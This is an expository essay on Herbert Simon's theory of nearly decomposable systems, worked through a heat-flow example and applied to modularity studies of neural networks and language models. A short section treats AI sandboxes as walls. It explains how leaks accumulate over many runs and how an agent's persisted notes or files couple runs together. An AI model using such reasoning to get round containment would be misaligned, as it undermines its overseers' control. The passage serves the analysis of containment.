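# Near decomposability and the containment and analysis of AI systems

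## Simon's theory of nearly decomposable systems

The parts of a nearly decomposable system interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. In an office building, for example, heat spreads faster within a room than between rooms, and in a large company, people talk mostly to others in their own department. Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the idea its standard form in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He wanted to know how anyone manages to understand a complicated thing whose parts all affect each other. His answer was that in many such things the parts affect each other very unequally, so one can first study each part alone, then study the whole using only a rough summary of each part.

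Two practices in AI assume something close to near decomposability. People who analyse a trained neural network want to study its parts one at a time, which works only if the parts depend little on each other. People who run AI agents put them behind boundaries, hoping that what happens inside has little effect outside. Simon's theory makes this assumption precise enough to check, and most of the ways it can fail also occur in a building with thin walls.

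### Hierarchy and the strength of interaction

Simon used "hierarchy" to mean any system made up of subsystems, each made up of smaller subsystems, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses not to divide. Such a system doesn't need anyone in charge. A cell is a hierarchy in this sense, and so is a book, with its chapters, sections and sentences. Simon explained why hierarchies are so common with a parable of two watchmakers. One builds from stable subassemblies and prospers because he loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to keep starting again from loose parts.

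Simon proposed identifying the subsystems of a society by looking at who interacts with whom, since they usually can't be seen directly, as those of a cell can. A chart of conversations will show dense clusters, which are the families, villages and firms. The same test works for most physical and biological systems, because their strongly interacting parts also tend to lie close together. Such a cluster is called a module, a group of components that interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. The coupling between two modules is the strength of their interaction.

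A statement about coupling needs a measure and a threshold. In chemistry, the measure can be bond energy. A typical covalent bond within a molecule has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, a hydrogen bond between molecules has an energy of about 10, and other attractions between molecules are weaker still. If an investigator sets the threshold just below the energy of a covalent bond, the modules are molecules, but if the threshold is low enough to include hydrogen bonds, the modules are larger clumps. Both choices are right for different purposes, so the modules can't be identified until someone has specified which links are weak enough to neglect.

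### The building with rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions split each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from one cubicle to the next. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. Several days later, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

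To put this in numbers, write down for every pair of cubicles the rate at which heat passes between them per degree of difference. Simon's illustration has three rooms and eight cubicles. For the first two rooms, A with three cubicles and B with two, the entries are these (a dash marks a pair with no common wall, or a cubicle paired with itself):

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
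| **A1** | – | 100 | – | 2 | – |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | – | 100 | – | – | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | – | – | 100 |
| **B2** | – | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

The large numbers fill square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. Simon called a table of this shape a nearly decomposable matrix, and wrote ε (epsilon) for the upper bound on the entries outside the blocks. But small entries add up. For example, cubicle B1 also borders the third room, and in the full table its four outside links total 6, against 100 inside its own room. A system with thousands of modules could have only tiny entries outside its blocks and still not be nearly decomposable, because the sum of those entries would affect each component.

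The blocks are easy to see here because the rows are already in the right order and Simon knew where the walls were. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, points out that the matrices of real systems are usually not arranged so clearly. Yang therefore splits the matrix by order of magnitude, looks for clusters among the strongest links, treats each cluster as a single point, and repeats with the next strongest links. Yang leaves it to people who know the subject matter to judge where one order of magnitude ends and the next begins.

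Simon summed up how nearly decomposable systems behave in two propositions. The first, short-run near independence, is that over a short enough period, what happens in one module is approximately independent of what is happening in the others. The second, long-run dependence through aggregates, is that over a long period a module depends on the others only through a summary of their overall state. This summary is called an aggregate variable, and in the building it is the average temperature of a room. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room can therefore replace many, and a problem with eight unknowns becomes one with three.

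A year earlier, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) had proved that a nearly decomposable system can be represented as two simpler systems superimposed: a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, and an aggregate system with one variable per block. They were writing for economists, who habitually study one market while ignoring its weak links to all the others and could use the result to determine when this was safe.

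### A case small enough to solve

In a simple example, two rooms have two cubicles each. Heat flows between the cubicles in a room at a rate of 1 per minute, so a cubicle gains one degree per minute for each degree its neighbour is warmer. A single link with a rate of 0.01 per minute joins a cubicle in the first room to one in the second.

In the first room by itself, the temperature a₁ changes at the rate a₂ − a₁, and a₂ changes at the rate a₁ − a₂. The difference between them therefore shrinks at a rate of twice its size per minute, so it decays as e^(−2t). Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its initial value, is half a minute.

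Heat moving within a room does not change the room's average temperature, so only the weak link between the rooms affects the averages. The link cools one of the two cubicles in the warmer room at 0.01 times the gap between the averages per minute, which lowers that room's average at 0.005 times the gap. It raises the other room's average at the same rate. The gap therefore closes at 0.01 of its size per minute, with a time constant of 100 minutes, two hundred times longer than the time constant within a room.

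Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, with the weak link between the middle two. After three minutes, their temperatures are about 24.8, 24.7, 5.3 and 5.2. The differences within each room have nearly disappeared, while the gap between the rooms' average temperatures has only fallen from 20 degrees to 19.5. That gap is 7.4 degrees after 100 minutes and about 0.1 after 500.

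Treating each room as a single number is an approximation, but this case is small enough to check it against the exact solution of all four equations. The following table shows this comparison for links of different strength.

| Rate of the link between rooms | Slow time constant, one number per room | Slow time constant, exact | Exact value is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 minutes | 100.5 minutes | 0.5% |
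| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 5% |
| 1 | 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 71% |

While the link between the rooms is weak, the error is about half the coupling, so a link ten times stronger makes the error about ten times larger. In the last row, this link is as strong as the links within the rooms, so the four cubicles form a single line with no division into rooms.

The same case shows how a disturbance spreads. If the whole building is at one temperature and a single cubicle is warmed by 10 degrees, its room settles at 5 degrees above normal within two or three minutes. Ten minutes after the start, the other room has warmed by less than a quarter of a degree, but eventually both rooms settle at 2.5 degrees above normal. If the link between the rooms were ten times weaker, this would take ten times longer, but the final temperature would be the same. In a system that conserves what flows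 through it, weak coupling therefore delays the spread without reducing the amount that eventually gets through. To limit that amount, something must remove heat in the meantime. If every cubicle also lost heat to the outside at a rate of 0.1 per minute, the second room's average temperature would never rise by as much as a tenth of a degree.

Whether parts are independent therefore depends on when one looks. Weinberger illustrates this in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* with a bathtub whose tap is running and whose drain is open. Widening the drain at first increases the outflow. The water level then drops, which lowers the pressure at the bottom, and the outflow falls until it again equals the inflow from the tap. Someone who measures the outflow at once will conclude that the size of the drain controls it, while someone who measures at the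 new steady state will conclude that only the tap does. Both measurements are sound. Weinberger adds that readers of Simon tend to dwell on the independence of the parts, although their dependence through aggregates is just as important.

### What the theorem assumes

Later authors usually speak of the Simon–Ando theorem, and of systems that are "nearly completely decomposable", where the extra word rules out strong links that run in one direction only. Much of their work concerns Markov chains, which are processes that jump between states at random, with chances that depend only on the current state. A chain's matrix lists those chances, and each row adds up to one. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) considers a matrix with large entries in its diagonal blocks, which correspond to modules, and small entries elsewhere. It describes what happens when one repeatedly multiplies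 this matrix by itself, which gives the chances after two steps, three steps and so on. In a fairly short first phase, the rows within each diagonal block become identical. The chances then depend on the module in which the process began, but not on the state within that module. In the long second phase, the pattern inside each module stays the same, and only the division of the total between modules changes. The first phase corresponds to the cubicles of one room reaching the same temperature, and the second to the slow evening out of temperature between rooms.

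The theorem requires linear relations, so twice the difference in temperature must give twice the flow. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, acknowledged in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the theorems had been proved only for linear systems, but added that the main results had since been found to hold for one class of nonlinear systems. They were referring to Fisher (1963), *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, which deals with prices in an economy and with where such a system ends up in the long run. This extension is too narrow to justify assuming the result for nonlinear systems in general.

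The coefficients must also stay fixed, so no wall may grow thinner while the building warms up. The links between modules must be weak enough, and Fisher and Ando argued that how weak depends on the accuracy one wants. For any standard of approximation short of perfection, some nonzero coupling is weak enough to meet it. This establishes that such a coupling exists, but an engineer who has measured a coupling of 0.05 cannot tell from the result whether the system qualifies.

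In a nearly decomposable system, the modules must hold together internally as well as being weakly linked to one another. *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes* (Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu, 2025) defines the property as having blocks of ordinary size on the diagonal and blocks of order ε off it, then adds two conditions it describes as standard. The process must settle inside each module at a speed that does not approach zero as ε does, and no module's share of the long-run probability may vanish with ε. The speed matters because, if a thick wall divided the first room into two cubicles that exchanged heat at only 0.01 per minute, they would need tens of minutes to reach the same temperature, much as the rooms do, and one thermometer could no longer represent both.

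Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends together on the largest coupling between modules, how well-behaved each module is internally, and how hard each module is to split. Truffet (1997), in *Near complete decomposability*, gives the error of Courtois's method as of order ε, where ε is the largest coupling. Halving a small coupling therefore roughly halves the error, as in the table above. The multiplier in front of ε differs from system to system, and a module that is easy to split can make it large.

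These statements concern the long-run state. For the path towards it, Sonnentag (2025), in *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, a bachelor's thesis that collects known bounds, gives a bound that applies to any simplified version of a Markov chain. The error after the next step is at most the present error plus a term for how badly one step of the simplified chain matches one step of the full chain. This guarantee weakens with every step. The true error may stay far below the bound, as it does in the building, where the temperatures converge and the differences left to get wrong shrink. But people who contain dangerous systems need a guarantee, so they have to take the number of steps into account.

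Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run state of such chains is quite sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. If a process leaves module A for module B with probability 0.001 per step, and returns with the same probability, it will spend half its time in each in the long run. If the true probability of leaving A is 0.002, it will spend only a third of its time in A, so an error of 0.001 changes A's share from a half to a third. The weak links are the ones an investigator is most tempted to neglect and finds hardest to measure, yet they alone determine how the total divides between modules in the long run.

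### Simon's own qualifications

Simon wrote that near decomposability is a strong property for a matrix to have, and that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have it. The smaller ε must be, the fewer qualify. He nevertheless held that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and that systems in which everything acts on everything else with nearly equal strength are far rarer. He expected this of things that evolved by stages because of the watchmaker argument. Kalantzis and colleagues observe that many computer systems also have the property, because their designers work in levels and components and keep most interaction inside a component.

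Simon also noted an exception to the rule that strong interaction goes with closeness. Nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific links over great distances. In a system with such wiring, the physical layout is a poor guide to the modules, and identifying them requires tracing the actual signals between its parts.

Another exception, from economics, is consumption, a subsystem with strong ties to most of the others. Tables of the flows of goods between industries show blocks, with heavy flows inside groups of related industries and little between groups, but consumers buy from nearly all the industries. Simon said that the notion of decomposability needs a slight change to accommodate consumption. It is a shared component, which many modules use and through which they can affect each other.

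A shared component can strongly couple modules whose direct links are weak. Suppose the two-room case also has a ventilation duct that exchanges heat with every cubicle at rate 1 per minute. The direct link through the wall still has rate 0.01, but the temperature gap between the rooms now closes with a time constant of about one minute instead of 100. Testing only the wall would miss this change. The rooms can still be analysed separately if the duct is treated as its own component. With the duct's temperature held fixed, each room drifts towards that temperature almost regardless of the other. The modules therefore remain nearly independent given the state of the shared component, and the analysis then depends on how well one knows and controls that state.

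Simon's last doubt was that many complex systems may have no hierarchy and, because people cannot follow them, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". A list of well-understood systems would then overstate how common near decomposability is, because nearly decomposable systems are easier to understand and so more likely to be listed. Simon did not settle whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only appears hierarchic because they miss the parts that are not. He thought his evolutionary argument made the first explanation at least half the truth.

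On a related point, Simon disagreed with the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued that the fine structure of the protein molecules in a living cell cannot simply average out, because its influence will eventually spread to the cell's behaviour at every level. Simon replied that one can separate the aspects of fine structure that govern slow development from those that govern fast metabolism. His reply explains well what must be true for biologists to take cells apart successfully, but it does not show that this is true of any given cell. Nearly the same disagreement arises over neural networks.

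### Neural networks, agents and what stands in for time

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Neither of the two reasons for expecting near decomposability applies to neural networks without further argument. Engineers choose the overall plan of a network but do not design the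 parts that form inside it, and training usually adjusts the whole network at once instead of joining subassemblies that were already stable.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the text. A typical layer changes these lists in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from other tokens, weighted according to the text's content. The second step works on each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list, and later layers work from the sum.

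Two of Simon's exceptions are thus part of the design. Attention works like his telephone wires, since the first word of a long document can strongly and directly affect the processing of the last. The running list works like consumption in the economy, since every layer draws on it and adds to it. We have to measure how heavily the parts of a trained network use these routes, because we can't tell from the design alone.

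An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might write a command to run a program or open a web page. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. It is often a simulated computer with its own files and little or no internet access, and it corresponds to the wall in Simon's building. A leak is any influence or information that crosses a boundary meant to stop it.

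Simon claimed only that his theories might be relevant to other kinds of system, and said that "application" would be too strong a term. In *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to the 1962 paper, Levin considers Simon's distinction between significant and superficial likeness as pertinent now as it was then. For AI, the likeness is incomplete in at least two respects. Networks are nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover them as it stands. The building also has a single clock, whereas several things could serve as the clock for an AI system, and "short run" has no meaning until one is chosen. In the small case, the link of 0.01 per minute was negligible for a few minutes and decisive after a few hundred. As a rough rule from the linear theory, one can neglect a link while the number of steps multiplied by the coupling per step stays far below one.

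The shortest timescale is measured in layers. When a network processes an input, information passes through the layers in order, and each layer is one step. The number of layers is fixed, commonly between a few dozen and somewhat over a hundred. With 100 layers, a coupling of 0.0001 per layer adds up to about 0.01 and is probably harmless, while a coupling of 0.01 adds up to about 1 and is not. The computation may end before the system reaches its long-run behavior. The assumption of fixed coefficients also generally fails, because each layer normally has its own weights and the couplings therefore change from step to step.

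Token generation adds a longer timescale over which parts of the network can affect each other. The model produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Whatever one part of the network contributed to the tenth token can reach any other part through the text at the five-thousandth token. An agent working on a long task may go through hundreds of thousands of these steps. Unlike the building in Simon's example, the text also grows, and a link that is weak at the start may not stay weak.

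If each run begins from the same state and leaves nothing behind, influence inside the system does not build up from one run to the next. The chance of at least one leak still grows with the number of runs. A sandbox that leaks in one run out of a thousand has a 63 percent chance of leaking at least once in a thousand independent runs. If the agent can leave notes, files or changes to shared code that later runs will pick up, the runs become steps in one long process, and what it leaves behind is a component they share.

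Training steps set the slowest timescale. Each step changes the weights, and therefore the coupling between whatever modules the network has. The Simon–Ando theorem assumes fixed coupling, so at most it could describe a network at one moment in training. A measurement made at that moment applies to the finished network only to the extent that the coupling has changed little in between, and researchers have to measure again to check this.

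## The view that trained networks divide into weakly linked parts

Many researchers expect training to divide a neural network into modules, although nobody designs them. The best evidence comes from large language models, where the neurons that matter most for grammar are mostly different from those that matter most for arithmetic or for judging how people feel. If these groups of neurons are modules in Simon's sense, an analyst can study one group without first understanding the rest, and removing one ability will do little harm to the others.

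### Why training might produce modules

People who expect modules in neural networks argue from the structure of the tasks. They can't use Simon's watchmaker argument, because training does not join stable subassemblies. Suppose a network must read two handwritten digits printed side by side and report the last digit of their sum. The neurons that read the left digit don't require input from those that read the right one until the network adds the results, so two separate readers and an adder are a natural solution.

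*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews simulations that support this argument. Networks that evolved in a changing environment became modular, especially when the goals changed but the subproblems stayed the same. These networks could keep the parts that still worked and change only how they combined them, and they adapted to new goals faster. Modules also formed in simulations where the goal never changed but every connection carried a penalty. Language model training meets these conditions only partly, because its objective stays the same and connections carry little or no penalty. But the text the model has to predict contains many kinds of problem, and Salatiello notes that training on several tasks at once also promotes modules.

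*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains this by interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may take grammar, deduction about the suspects, a guess at someone's motive and some physics about a bullet's path. If the same neurons did all of this, their signals would interfere, and each training step that improved one ability would disturb the others. Using separate neurons avoids both problems. This is a reason to expect training to separate abilities, but it doesn't establish how far the separation goes. A network can also tolerate some interference, as it does in superposition, where it stores more features (directions in its activity that represent something recognisable) than it has neurons.

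The circuits programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues began with an image-recognition network, also supports this view. Its central claim is that researchers can understand a trained network piece by piece. They look for small groups of connected neurons, called circuits, and work out from the weights what each group computes. In the image network, one circuit combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a detector for cars. In language models, the best-known example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs". An attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head, in a later layer, uses these marks to find what followed "Mrs" last time.

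Tracing a circuit gives good evidence that one function has an intelligible mechanism, but weaker evidence about coupling, because it doesn't measure how strongly the rest of the network acts on the circuit. Simon's worry about selection also applies, since the circuits people have understood are probably among the easiest to isolate. Salatiello also reports a less favourable result. Researchers located the part of a network that carried out a particular rule, but the network did not reuse that part when they presented the same rule in a new combination.

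### Four measures

To measure modules, researchers first need a list of components and a number for the link between each pair. The simplest choice is to treat neurons as the components and to use the absolute size of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. The normalised cut, or n-cut, then scores any division of the network into k modules X₁ to X_k:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

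Here W is the total strength of the links that leave a module, and vol is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons, counting each internal link twice. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) notes that dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of link strength that crosses a module's boundary. For rooms A and B of Simon's building taken alone, the n-cut is 6/406 + 6/206, or about 0.044, so the average share is about 2 percent.

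Newman's Q, named after a physicist who studies networks, compares a division with what chance would produce. For each module, one takes the fraction of all link strength that lies inside it and subtracts the fraction expected if the same link ends were joined at random:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the fraction inside module i and aᵢ is the fraction of all link ends attached to it. The two rooms score 0.43, and they would score 0.44 if the wall between them let no heat through. The highest possible score depends on the number of modules. Two equal modules without any link between them score 0.5, and ten score 0.9, so a higher Q doesn't always mean weaker coupling.

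The result also depends on what counts as a link. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, applied Q to the similarity between neurons rather than to the weights. Some of their measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, and others compare how neurons affect the output. In 249 small networks trained to recognise digits, the groups based on inputs had little in common with the groups based on outputs. Two analysts could therefore divide the same layer differently and both be right about what they measured.

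Most work on language models starts from tasks. Researchers list the most important neurons for each task and calculate the overlap between two lists, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with 100 in common have an overlap of 100/1,900, or 5.3 percent. Researchers can then test the lists by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what it contributes. If abilities are separate, ablating the neurons for one task should damage similar tasks much more than different ones, and the ratio of the damage to similar tasks to the damage to different ones measures how selective the ablation is.

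### The clusterability studies of 2020 and 2021

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the n-cut to small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits, items of clothing or tiny photographs, and further training then pruned them, removing 90 percent of their weights. The researchers compared each network with 320 copies in which the weights within each layer were shuffled at random. The copies have the same weights as the original, so if the original is more clusterable, the cause must be how training arranged those weights.

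All ten networks trained on clothing were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, and so were seven of the ten trained on digits. Of the ten trained on photographs, only one was more clusterable than all of its copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The differences between trained networks and their shuffled copies were also small. In the networks trained on digits, about 50 percent of link strength crossed module boundaries, compared with 51 percent in the shuffled copies and about 60 percent in networks before training. The 2020 study described the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

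A year later, Filan and colleagues extended the work to larger networks, including several that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The following table shows some results of both studies, converted into the share of link strength that crosses a boundary. The share tends to rise with the number of modules, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Network | Modules | Trained | Shuffled |
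|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits, pruned (2020) | 4 | 50% | 51% |
| The same, trained with dropout (2020) | 4 | 46% | 51% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (2021) | 12 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (2021) | 12 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet (2021) | 12 | 24.2% | 24.5% |
| VGG-16 variant, small photographs, no pruning or dropout (2021) | 12 | 68% | 32% |

Inception-V3 has the lowest share, probably because its designers built it with parallel branches. Its shuffled copies have almost the same share, so the way training arranged the weights explains very little of the low figure. Training left the network in the last row far less clusterable than expected by chance.

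Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random so that a network can't rely on any one of them, made the small networks more clusterable. Lange and colleagues found that dropout also raised Q, and explained that it makes groups of neurons behave as near-copies of one another. Such copies form tight clusters even if the network has not divided its work, so these results support modules less than they seem to.

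Other experiments tested the reasons for expecting modules. In the 2020 study, networks trained on random noise with random labels became no more clusterable than their shuffled copies when they failed to learn the labels. Networks that memorised a smaller set did become more clusterable, so clusters seem to come from learning something and not from the training procedure alone. Filan and colleagues then trained networks on the task with two digits side by side. After pruning, 70 percent of link strength crossed a boundary, against 77 percent in shuffled copies. In a control task, where both digits were always the same and there was nothing to add, the figures were 74 and 75 percent. The argument from structured tasks predicts this difference, but it nearly disappeared when clothing replaced the digits. A network trained on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, reading digits and counting lines,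 was no more clusterable than one trained on line counting alone.

These studies established that training often produces weak clustering in the weights. In the ImageNet networks, between a quarter and two-thirds of link strength crossed module boundaries, which is too much for them to count as nearly decomposable by this measure. But the measure uses only the weights, and a large weight on a neuron that is almost never active has little influence. A network might therefore keep its computations separate even where its weights do not show it.

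### Separate neurons for separate abilities

Han and colleagues looked at computations directly in six language models from four model families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, chosen because a different network in the human brain supports each one. Eight tasks tested language, twenty formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and reading code), nine reasoning about the physical world, and nine social reasoning.

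Every problem came in two versions that differed slightly but had different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". For each neuron, the researchers took the difference between its activity on the two versions and multiplied it by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. A neuron scored high only if it responded to the change and affected the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

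Two lists from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, which means that the two tasks shared about 23 percent of their neurons. For lists from different domains, the average overlap was 3.0 percent, or about 6 percent of neurons shared. Random lists of that length would share only 0.1 percent. So abilities in different domains use largely different neurons, but they share far more than they would by chance. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing the domains, came close to recovering all four. Grouping the tasks by similarity of wording worked much less well, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the result.

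Overlap alone does not prove that the neurons matter, so the researchers also ablated them. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they ran the model on the second task and gave the neurons listed for the first the activity they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not, a ratio of 10.3.

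| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Language is by far the most separate domain. Removing its neurons left reasoning almost intact, and in one example a model still gave the right physical explanation but made grammatical errors. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The overall average also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Many of those pairs are closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If the four domains count equally, the losses are about 19 and 2.4 points, a ratio of about 8.

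The size of the loss depends on the kind of ablation, because swapping in activity from the other version of a problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one of the six models, the researchers instead replaced the activity with its average value. Losses within a domain then fell to between 2 and 8 points, but the ratios were still between 3 and 13. The neurons therefore remain selective under this gentler ablation, but are less essential than the figure of 25.9 suggests.

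As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a weaker pattern, with an overlap 2.7 times higher within domains than between them, and nearly all of it came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. This makes it unlikely that the tasks or the method produce the four groups automatically. The result doesn't prove that a model needs separate neurons to reason, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which left the method little to detect, and because 0.1 percent of its neurons is only about 37.

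### Comparing the ratio with Simon's

In Simon's building, links inside a room are 50 to 100 times stronger than links between rooms. That ratio compares the rates at which one component acts directly on another, while the ratio of 10 for language models compares losses of accuracy after the effects of an ablation have passed through all the later layers. The two ratios therefore don't show that language models are nearly decomposable to a degree five or ten times lower than the building.

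In the two-room case, links within a room are 100 times stronger than links between rooms, but the ratio of the effects can be much smaller. Ten minutes after someone warms one cubicle, its room is about 20 times as far above normal temperature as the other room. After 100 minutes it is only about twice as far above normal, although the coupling hasn't changed. No one can therefore work back from a ratio of 10 to the coupling in a language model without knowing how disturbances grow or fade from layer to layer.

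Accuracy also misses small effects. An ablation that makes the right answer less probable, but still more probable than the wrong one, counts as harmless. The ratio also fails to separate coupling between groups from the sharing of neurons. Ablating a neuron that is on two lists will damage both tasks even if neither group influences the other. To get a number comparable with Simon's, researchers would have to slightly change the activity of one group and measure the change in the other, layer by layer.

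### Neurons below the cut

One objection is that the top 0.1 percent of neurons may be unusual and the rest may be thoroughly mixed. This can be checked because Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with shorter and longer lists. The overlaps in this table are averages over the six models. The losses come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and give the four domains equal weight.

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Loss within domains (points) | Loss between domains (points) | Ratio of losses |
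|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The objection is largely right. As the lists grow, the ratio of losses falls from 12.9 to 2.6 and the ratio of overlaps from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues note that longer lists are bound to overlap more, but random lists of 5 percent of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6 percent, so chance explains little of the rise to 10.2 percent. The table supports their conclusion that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons.

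Someone who wants to weaken one ability with little damage to the rest can use a short list of neurons, but analysing the ability as a module, and ignoring everything outside it, requires a list that contains most of what the ability uses. When a domain's list holds 5 percent of the neurons, ablating them already lowers performance on the other domains by 16.6 points. The lists also leave out attention, the step that moves information between tokens.

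*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across many tasks. These neurons seem to be a shared component, and the short lists may omit them because a method that searches for what is special about each task tends to miss what tasks share. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examined all 939,008 neurons of the relevant type in three smaller models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. By its measure of selectivity, no neuron's share for a single subject area exceeded 0.60, but around 1 percent of neurons exceeded that level for particular languages and computer code. A model may therefore have separate neurons for some divisions of its work and not for others. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a division that preserves average accuracy may change a network's answers in borderline cases.

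### Modules that include every neuron

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of short lists by assigning every neuron to a module. They recorded each neuron's activity on a varied set of texts in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm sorted neurons and texts together into 5 to 20 groups, moving one neuron or text at a time to the group that most improved a score. The score was higher when neurons were active on the texts in their own group, and lower when the groups were too unequal in size.

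The groups matched recognizable subjects. With ten modules, one of the models had a module for algorithmic programming, and with twenty it had separate modules for analysing code and for software systems. This resembles Simon's hierarchy of subsystems inside subsystems. A chart of activity showed high values for each module on its own texts and low values elsewhere, much like the blocks in a nearly decomposable matrix. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 modules could identify a text's category about 82 percent of the time.

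Despite the paper's title, this does not show that the modules are decoupled. The algorithm had to put each neuron in exactly one module, so the absence of overlap was a condition of the search. The chart shows blocks because the score is higher for groupings that produce them. The researchers also measured only which neurons are active together and did not ablate any of them. Modules may be active together because they respond to the same input, and modules that are never active together may still be linked. Activity patterns can suggest where the modules are, but finding out how weakly they are linked requires disturbing one module and observing the others. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also found distinct clusters in language models, but without the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems.

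### The choice of axes

All of these studies of language models describe a network by its neurons, and a different description can give a different verdict. Suppose that two quantities, x and y, do not affect each other at all, and that x decays at rate 1 and y at rate 2:

x′ = −x
y′ = −2y

Someone who doesn't know this might measure u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 instead, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. Substituting gives

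u′ = −1.5u + 0.5v
v′ = 0.5u − 1.5v

Each quantity now seems to depend on the other a third as strongly as on itself, although nothing in the system has changed. If the decay rates were 1 and 100, the self-terms would be −50.5 and the cross-terms 49.5, and two separate quantities would look almost completely coupled. Likewise, a network could consist of separate modules even if each of its neurons takes part in several of them.

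*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes this case for real networks. It argues that earlier work confused the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. Its modules are subspaces, or sets of directions in a network's activity, which can be "rotated off the coordinate axes". The test is again ablation. Removing one subspace must damage one computation and spare a second, and removing another subspace must do the reverse. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* also looks beyond single neurons. It reports that, among 16,384 features extracted from each layer of two small models, those that are active together form communities, as regions of the brain's cortex do.

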